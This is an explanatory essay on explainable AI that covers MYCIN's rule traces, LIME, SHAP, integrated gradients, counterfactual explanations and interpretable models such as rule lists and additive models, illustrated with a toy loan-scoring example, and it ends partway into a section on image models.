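# What explainable AI shows about how a model reached its output, and the dilemmas it creates for developers

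## What it means to show how an output was reached

Explainable AI, or XAI, is a set of methods meant to help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. A lender might use them to give reasons for refusing a loan, and an engineer might use them to find out why a model keeps making the same mistake. The name is fairly recent. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that people generally credit it to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The problem is much older, and the developers of one early system, a medical program called MYCIN, took it seriously.

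### A program that printed its own rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on which organism was probably causing a patient's infection and which drugs to give. Its medical knowledge consisted of numbered if-then rules that came from experts. Under Rule 9, for example, if an organism was round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), MYCIN concluded with a certainty of 0.8 that it was *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could establish the identity and checked their conditions. If it lacked a fact, it tried further rules or asked the physician.

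A physician using MYCIN could type WHY at any question. In an example from Scott, Clancey and colleagues' *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN has just asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays Rule 37, with the conditions already settled (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) separated from the one still open. If the infection did not start in hospital, the rule gives a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displays Rule 3, one step up, which uses the family to work out the organism's identity. Typing HOW shows how a settled condition was established. For the claim about oxygen, it displays Rule 27. For the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered.

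MYCIN kept a record, called the history tree, of every goal it pursued, every rule it tried for that goal, and whether the rule succeeded or why it failed. An explanation was a printout of part of that record, so it required no separate theory of what the program was doing. The explanation and the path to the output (the steps by which a system turns a given input into a given output) were the same thing. The explanation facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then found a way to translate the rules into English for physicians, and Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

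Even so, the record left out a good deal. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and being surprised at how little the explanations helped them. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug builds up in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule doesn't include that reason. The order of the questions was sometimes no more informative. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. A physician who wondered why alcoholism came up before steroids might look for a medical strategy when the order came only from the rule numbers. The trace accurately recorded what the program did, but a student could read all of it without learning why the advice was good medicine.

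### Why a trained network has no such list

Developers of a modern neural network choose the general form of its calculation and a training procedure, which adjusts a very large number of internal values, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the training examples. As OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts it, developers "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The trained network takes an input as a list of numbers. Its first layer multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function. The next layer does much the same with the new numbers, and so on until the network produces an output.

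An engineer with access to the network can print every multiplication, which is a more complete record than MYCIN ever kept. But no single line of the printout has a meaning of its own, unlike Rule 37. A single weight in the middle of a network rarely corresponds to a topic such as hospitals or debts. It contributes a little to many outputs, and each output depends on many weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the strategies of the company's Claude models are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word, and calls these strategies "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

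Large language models, the networks behind Claude and ChatGPT, complicate this because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". The network calculates a probability for each possible next token: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The system draws a token according to these probabilities, say "all", adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, where "the" now gets 0.77. A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds, each of which depends on the tokens that came before. Chance can also affect the output, since another run might draw "the" instead of "all" and produce a different sentence. The same process can be used to make decisions. Jurafsky and Martin classify the mood of a sentence by comparing the probabilities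 of "positive" and "negative" as the next token, and a lender could do the same with "approve" and "refuse".

### One refusal and three questions

A much smaller model makes it easier to see what an explanation would have to contain. Suppose a lender scores the risk of each applicant from two yes/no facts: whether the applicant has a recent late payment (L) and whether the applicant has high debt (H). The lender refuses anyone who scores 30 or more. Its model, Model A, gives these scores:

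| Recent late payment (L) | High debt (H) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 20 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 20 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 60 | Refuse |

An applicant with a late payment and high debt scores 60, and the lender refuses her. When she asks why, she could be asking which inputs mattered, how the model computed the score, or whether the decision was right. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others.

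The table shows that the refusal depended on both the late payment and the debt. Had only one of them been absent, she would have scored 20 and got the loan. It is harder to say how much each one contributed. Either fact alone adds 10 points to the starting score of 10, but the two together add 50. The extra 30 points come only from the combination, and any method that gives each fact a single number has to allocate those 30 points somehow.

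Different computations could produce the same table. One program might store the four scores and look up the right one. Another might calculate 10 + 10L + 10H + 30LH, where L and H are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both programs give every applicant the same score, so somebody would have to look inside to find out which one the lender runs. The difference matters more for a large network than for this example, where anyone can try all four cases. Nobody can try every input to a large network, and how it computes its outputs may be the best clue to what it will do on the untried ones.

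Whether the decision was right depends on things outside the model: whether borrowers with both marks really default that much more often, whether 30 is a sensible cut-off, and whether the late payment on the applicant's file is hers. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question "why am I not credit-worthy", and they remark that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble distinguishing causes inside a model from causes in the world. A model can predict well from a proxy that doesn't cause the outcome. A perfect account of its arithmetic would then explain why the applicant got a score of 60 but not why she might fail to repay, a gap the tetracycline rule also had.

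### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one true

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. Well-known examples are SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs, and counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues see some irony in dealing with one complex system by adding another.

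A readable model needs no second system, because it is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. (The literature also calls such models "interpretable", "glass-box" or "white-box".) *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), a study of XAI and European law, treats these models as complete explanations of themselves, provided they are small enough to take in. Model A's table has four rows, but a table of the same kind for twenty yes/no facts would have 1,048,576, too many for anyone to read, even though each row would be just as simple.

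Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering how the model decides in general. "The lender refused this applicant because she has both a late payment and high debt" is local. "Model A puts an applicant over the limit only when both facts are present" is global. For Model A it is easy to get from one to the other, but in a large model a correct explanation of one decision may be a poor guide to the next. Fresz and colleagues add that a refused applicant wants the reasons in her own case, while someone checking whether a product is safe may need to know how the whole model behaves.

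An explanation can be convincing without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", from faithfulness, "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then supplies explanations for another model's decisions. Its sentences will sound like good reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to what the other model did. Jacovi and Goldberg call confusing the two properties dangerous, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

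Martens and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Many loan officers would find that reason plausible, but for Model A it would be false, since the model has no such input. "She was refused because of her high debt" is misleading in a subtler way. Debt did matter, but an applicant with high debt alone scores 20 and gets the loan, so anyone relying on that explanation would mispredict the outcome for an applicant with high debt and a clean payment record. Cases like this are a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view and their distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, and also requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it. A faithful explanation may also strike an expert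 as absurd, and sometimes the expert will be right because the model is at fault.

DARPA's four-year programme, which began in May 2017, focused on the user. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams worked on such systems, using three broad strategies: fitting a simpler model to the behaviour of an opaque one, designing models with a more readable structure, and changing deep networks so that they learn more explainable features or generate explanations themselves. The programme assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Another team studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN decades earlier, lists his work for that team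 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.

Gunning and Aha hold that an explanation should be judged by how well it helps people, so the programme's experiments measured users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust. Turek, a later manager of the programme, reports in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but this is evidence of little beyond the explanations' plausibility. A more demanding study tested what radiologists could predict after a system explained its decisions on chest images by showing examples. They became better at predicting what the algorithm would decide than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung, so what they had learned about the model was distinct from the truth about the patient.

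Researchers hold four broad views on how to answer the refused applicant when the lender's model is too complex to read. Some would keep the model and explain it after training, with methods such as SHAP and counterfactuals. Others think the lender should use a model people can read, so that no one has to reconstruct how it reached a decision. Researchers who work on language models often try to follow the model's own steps, either in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) or in the activity inside the network. A fourth group doubts that the applicant's greatest need is to know how the model reached its decision, and would have the lender test the system and justify its decisions instead.

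## The case for explaining a model after training

A lender's most accurate model for predicting defaults may be one that nobody can interpret, such as a neural network or a combination of a thousand decision trees. Supporters of post-hoc explanation would have the lender use the model anyway and explain it with a second method, which only needs to feed the model inputs and record the outputs. Researchers call such a method "model-agnostic" because it works on any model.

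Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that insisting on readable models reduces accuracy and flexibility. For example, a program that judges whether a sentence is favourable has to handle more words than a short list of rules can cover, and a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of its neighbours. If the explanation is separate from the model, developers can use whatever model handles the task and still adapt the explanation to its audience. The paper mentions one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. The explanation can be in words even if the model turns each word into a list of numbers. If a lender replaces its model, its loan officers can keep getting the same kind of explanation.

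### LIME: a simple model of one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The method relies on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a particular input, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight.

Suppose a program has filed a message under "atheism". LIME treats the message as a set of words, makes thousands of copies with some words removed at random, and runs the program on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving each word a weight so that the weights of the words left in a copy add up to roughly the program's output for that copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fitting, and only a few words, perhaps ten, can have a weight. Those words and their weights are the explanation.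 For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words.

LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the model. L measures how badly g reproduces the model's outputs on altered copies of the input, π gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and Ω penalises complex explanations.

Model A allows only four versions of an applicant, so the calculation can be done by hand. If all four count equally, the best linear model is 2.5 + 25L + 25H. It misses every score in the table by 7.5 points, and gives the refused applicant 52.5 instead of 60, because a linear model cannot reproduce the 30 points that come only from the combination. If her own row counts fully, the rows with one fact changed count half, and the row with both changed counts a quarter, the weight of each fact rises from 25 to 30. The numbers therefore depend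 on the size of neighbourhood chosen.

LIME addresses the applicant's first question, which inputs mattered, but only for cases like hers. It cannot show how the model computed the score, because a stored table and a formula with the same outputs would get the same explanation. It also obscures interactions between inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues report that for the sentence "This is not bad", LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although the sentence is favourable only because the two words appear together.

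LIME's creators tested it on models simple enough that they knew which features each one used, and it recovered more than 90% of those features. They accept that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if a model is highly non-linear even near the input. LIME can still measure how well its linear model fits the altered copies of the input and show the user the result.

### SHAP: dividing the score fairly

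LIME's rule for weighting the copies was a matter of judgement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) looked for a method based on principles instead. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a starting value plus one number for each input. To choose those numbers, they used Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In their method, SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline, the reference input against which SHAP measures each contribution.

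The baseline is an applicant with neither a late payment nor high debt, who scores 10. We then add the refused applicant's two facts one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. If the late payment comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 20 and gets 10 points. If it comes second, it raises the score from 20 to 60 and gets 40. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so the late payment gets (10 + 40)/2 = 25. High debt gets 25 by the same calculation, because SHAP splits the 30 points from the combination equally. Together, the two facts account for the whole rise from 10 to 60.

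For n features, the attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. For the late payment in Model A, S is either empty or contains only high debt, and each case has a share of one half.

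Lundberg and Lee justify this division by three conditions:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. The LIME calculation above failed the first when it reached 52.5 instead of 60. They also asked people to share out credit in small invented cases. In one, three men scored 5, 4 and 0, and together they earned $5 because the best score was 5. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of its rivals, which suggests that the division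 seems fair to people who already understand the model.

The proof does not determine which baseline to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that every one of them defines importance through choices of this kind. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with high debt and a clean payment record, who scores 20. The late payment now gets all 40 points of the difference and high debt gets nothing, because both applicants have high debt. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output as the baseline. If the lender's applicants were spread evenly over the four rows, the average would be 27.5 and each fact would get 16.25. Each of these results correctly explains why her score is higher than that of a particular baseline, whether a spotless applicant, a punctual borrower with high debt, or the average applicant. She needs to know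 which comparison the lender has made.

Readers can also easily mistake an attribution for a prediction of what would happen if a fact changed. Subtracting the 25 points attributed to the applicant's debt from her score of 60 leaves 35, still above the limit of 30, so she might conclude that paying off the debt would not have got her the loan. In fact, it would have lowered her score to 20, which is under the limit. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) helps by extending the method to report interactions separately. For Model A, it gives 10 points to each fact and 30 to the pair.

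### Why exact SHAP is expensive

Each feature can have either the applicant's value or the baseline value, so n features give 2ⁿ combinations to score. Model A has four, a model with 30 features has more than a billion, and one with 79 has about 6 × 10²³.

In practice, software estimates Shapley values from a sample. One method draws random orders and averages the changes. Another builds on LIME. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values if the copies are weighted in one particular way, and their method, Kernel SHAP, runs that procedure on a sample of the combinations.

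A popular refinement is to sample combinations in opposite pairs, so that each feature has the applicant's value in one and the baseline value in the other. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's outputs for opposite combinations. In Model A, the paired outputs are 60 and 10 (both facts, neither fact) and 20 and 20 (one fact, the other fact). The differences are 50 and 0, and half their sum is 25, as before. Their estimator builds on this result. On a health dataset with 79 features, it used 5,864 runs of the model, and its mean squared error was about one-sixtieth of the error from sampling random orders. For cases where each run takes a lot of computation, for instance because it means retraining a model, Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026), in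 *ShaplEIG*, choose each new combination by how much they expect it to reveal about the Shapley values.

For some kinds of model, the values can be computed exactly. Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that does this for decision trees without going through all the combinations. They calculated that a sampling method would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease data, and over three years to include the interactions. Their algorithm is faster because it uses the structure of the trees, which also limits it to tree-based models.

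### Gradients

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and going through them in even one random order would take 10,000 runs of the network. Computing gradients takes far less work. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly, and standard neural network software can compute it for all inputs at once.

Plain gradients can miss an input that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises with x until both reach 1 and then stays level. Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and the method attributes none of the change to x.

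Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network, x is the input and x′ is the baseline, often a black image. The fraction α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. A sum over 20 to 300 steps usually comes within 5% of the exact integral.

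If the lender computes Model A as 10 + 10L + 10H + 30LH, the slope for a late payment is 10 + 30H. H rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line, so the average slope is 25, the same as the SHAP value. However, the calculation uses applicants with half a late payment, and it would be impossible if the program only stored four scores, because a list has no slopes. This method is therefore not model-agnostic in the way LIME and Kernel SHAP are.

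Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which both start at 0 and rise to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the straight line between the start and end points, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They had argued that reasonable conditions single out integrated gradients. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but four other sets of conditions each single out the method within a class of methods.

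One of the original conditions, implementation invariance, limits what this kind of explanation can show. It requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. That is sensible if the question is which inputs mattered, but it means the attributions cannot reveal how the network computed its output. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed the network's logic.

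### Counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant may care more about what would have got her the loan than about how to divide 50 points. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling her that. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. Under Model A, the applicant could be told that she would have got the loan without the late payment, or that she would have got it without the high debt, since removing either lowers her score to 20.

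With more features, a computer has to search for the nearest input that gets a different outcome. Wachter and colleagues look for an input x′ that makes this quantity small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output f(x′) that differs from the desired output y′, and the search raises λ until the two outputs are close enough. The second term is the distance between x′ and the real input x. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This keeps income in pounds from outweighing a count of missed payments, and the search tends to change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

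They tried this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. A cruder distance measure gave absurd results, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. The recommended measure gave statements such as "with an exam score of 34.0 you would have an average predicted grade". For both black students among the five examples, the nearest counterfactual changed their race to white as well as raising their exam score, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the output depends on the inputs.

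Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these aims requires describing the model's internal logic. If the late payment on the applicant's file belongs to someone else, she can see from the first counterfactual that correcting the error would reverse the refusal. If the record is right, she can work on the change described in the second. Counterfactuals can therefore help expose a decision based on wrong data, but they cannot show whether 30 is a sensible limit. A single counterfactual may depend on something she cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several. Each one also assumes that everything else stays the same. Someone who empties her bank account to clear a debt may miss her next payment, and a method that doesn't model cause and effect will not account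 for that risk.

### What explanations have uncovered

Defenders of post-hoc methods can point to faults that these methods found and ordinary testing missed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages. Of those messages, 99% were in the atheism group. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages. A second version, trained without many of these accidental clues, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have chosen the one that did worse on new data. People with no training in machine learning also improved the first classifier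 by striking out irrelevant words from LIME's explanations, in three rounds that took less than 11 minutes in total.

In another experiment, they deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small, and seeing the same pictures a second time may have helped the students a little.

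Sundararajan and colleagues found a design fault in a chemistry network using integrated gradients. Several atoms in a molecule got identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to a step that did not properly combine atom and bond information. Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to monitor a model in a hospital and identify which features were making its predictions worse over time.

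Debugging is a favourable case for these methods because the developer can check the explanation. If it hints that the model relies on the word "Posting", she can count the word in the training data, and a wrong hint wastes only a few minutes of her time. Someone refused a loan usually has no way to check the lender's explanation.

Lundberg and colleagues also dispute that a simpler model is always easier to learn from. They simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a linear model began to give weight to features that didn't affect the outcome, so it gave a misleading picture of the data even though its arithmetic was easy to read.

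### Whether a simplified account can give understanding

Some critics call post-hoc explanations rationalisations. LIME, for example, explains a network's output with a weighted sum, which is a different calculation from the network's and sometimes gives a different output. These critics therefore think that a person who reads the weighted sum only appears to understand the network.

A reply from the philosophy of science is that scientists learn a great deal from models with both of these faults. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real gas is like that, and the more complicated van der Waals equation is more accurate. But a student who learns the simpler law still understands something about gases. Even the false assumption is informative, because from it she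 learns that the attraction between molecules hardly matters under ordinary conditions. LIME's greyed-out patches are similar, in that the network may have made some use of those pixels, but treating their influence as zero directs attention to the ones that made a real difference.

Sometimes a model has to leave out things that matter. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists have used a model with infinitely many bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove other influences on evolution, which makes the long-run benefit of returning favours easier to see. Similarly, an applicant may learn more from the effects of small changes to her own file than from a full account of the network. Understanding comes in degrees, and this defence requires only that a partly false explanation can provide a useful amount of it.

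The comparison with physics also sets a standard for explanations, because physicists know the conditions under which the gas law breaks down. A LIME explanation covers only a small neighbourhood of one model, so somebody has to check how well it fits there. Different methods also sometimes disagree about the same decision. Even Ribeiro and colleagues accept that law or ethics may require an exact explanation in some fields, and that a black box may then be unacceptable however well a second method describes it.

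## The case for models that people can read directly

A lender with a readable model can show a refused applicant the actual calculation behind the decision. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for people to inspect.

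### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that if a post-hoc explanation reproduced everything the model does, the lender could discard the model and make its decisions with the explanation. As long as the lender still needs the model, the explanation must differ from it for some applicants. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant who sees only the explanation can't tell whether she is one of them.

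Even a second model that matched the original's outputs could misrepresent how the original computed them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Those two factors correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule that mentions race, and that rule would mislead a defendant about the calculation. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica was misled in this way when it fitted a model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She would rather call these second models "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

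Rudin's argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true and still much simpler than the model. For example, under Model A, the refused applicant would have got the loan without the late payment. Rudin's separate objection to counterfactuals is that they leave out too much. A lender might tell someone to cut their debt by $5,000 and raise their savings by half, not knowing that they would have found it easier to get a job that paid $500 more a week. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, conjecturing that explanations of single decisions can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple, and proving that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if all we know about the model is that it has a slope everywhere.

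Defenders of post-hoc methods mostly accept that the explanations are approximate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that people also rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the x-ray. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. The paper also acknowledges experiments in which explanations made people rely on the system too much, or made the human-AI team's decisions worse. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for scientific research, provided scientists test what the explanations suggest.

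Most refused applicants, unlike radiologists and scientists, can't check an explanation. Hatherley and colleagues illustrate the danger with a manager who rejects a project and blames the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the project, but finding the money won't change the manager's mind. Similarly, paying off a debt won't reverse an applicant's refusal if the debt played no part in it.

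### Rule lists and point scores

There is no general test for whether a model is readable. Rudin says it depends on the field, but for data in tables it often means having few terms, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
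3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The user goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. It looks like something from MYCIN, but experts wrote MYCIN's rules, whereas an algorithm called CORELS found these in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

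If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Trying every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them without checking them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

According to Rudin, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1% of these incorrectly, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain a mistake. The short list is also easier to challenge, because anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no prior offences.

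Scoring systems add up points to make a prediction. One that Rudin describes uses five items to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, one for being 18 to 24 at release, and minus one for being 40 or older. If neither of the other two items applies, a 22-year-old with two prior arrests gets 2 points, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 73.1%, and a 45-year-old with the same record gets 0 points, or 26.9%.

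Doctors have designed hundreds of scoring systems by hand, which is slow. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables. RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind the arrest score, instead searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that fit the data well, with a penalty for each item it uses. Fitting an ordinary statistical model and rounding its weights is simpler, but tends to make the model less accurate.

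A lender could use a scoring system too. Suppose it scores applicants with Model B:

score = 10 + 25L + 25H

L, H and the limit of 30 are the same as for Model A. An applicant with neither mark scores 10, an applicant with one scores 35, and an applicant with both scores 60. The refused applicant has both, so her score is the 10 points that everyone gets, plus 25 for the late payment and 25 for the debt. She can also see that she would have had to remove both marks to change the decision, because removing one would leave her at 35, still above the limit.

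All of this comes from the formula the lender used. The 25s are steps in the calculation, so she doesn't need to choose a baseline or average over different orders to get them. They are also the same for every applicant, because Model B has no term for the combination of the two marks.

### Adding up curves

Points are a crude way to handle a feature such as age, because its effect may be flat for decades and then rise steeply. A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also allows some pairs of features:

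g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the prediction, such as the probability that a patient will die, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of a pair of features. The function g converts the probability to log odds so that the contributions can be added. The algorithm fits the single-feature curves first. It then ranks the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they could account for, and keeps the best few.

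A person can read the model from a graph of each curve and a coloured grid for each pair. Model A fits this form, with one pair term worth 30 points. Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs in a model of deaths from pneumonia. One was age and cancer. Risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. The curve for age alone was flat up to 50 and rose fastest between 66 and 90. A fever above 41.5°C added at least one point to the score. For a patient with a total score of −2, one extra point raises the predicted risk of death from about 12% to about 27%.

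Additive models also suit lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin reports that one team entered an additive model instead and won a prize.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model followed work from the mid-1990s, when researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Their neural networks were the most accurate models. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

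Doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia. But when the researchers asked them about the rule that asthma lowered the risk of death, they thought the pattern was probably real, as Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. The data recorded what happened to them after this care, but the researchers needed to know what would happen without it, because they wanted to use the model to decide who should get a hospital bed. A model that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home.

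The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the data, but they worried that there might be similar patterns nobody had noticed. Perhaps pregnant women also got more intensive care, and so looked safer than they were. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method that assigns one weight to each feature.

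Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on data from 14,199 of these patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original team had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that the predictions were lower because these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more intensive treatment. The graph for heart rate also showed that nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

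An expert can easily delete the asthma term from an additive model. Redrawing the term so that asthma raises the risk takes medical judgement, because the data contain little about how patients with asthma fare without intensive care.

A post-hoc method might have found the asthma pattern too. Rudin says that even an explained black box would have revealed a similar problem in a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on x-rays. The additive model's advantage is that doctors can check every term, including ones they had no reason to suspect, and change any of them without retraining the model.

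### Named concepts for images

These methods don't transfer well to images, because a single pixel means very little, so a short list of them would explain nothing. Rudin describes a network that instead compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might match a bird's head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities to decide on a species.

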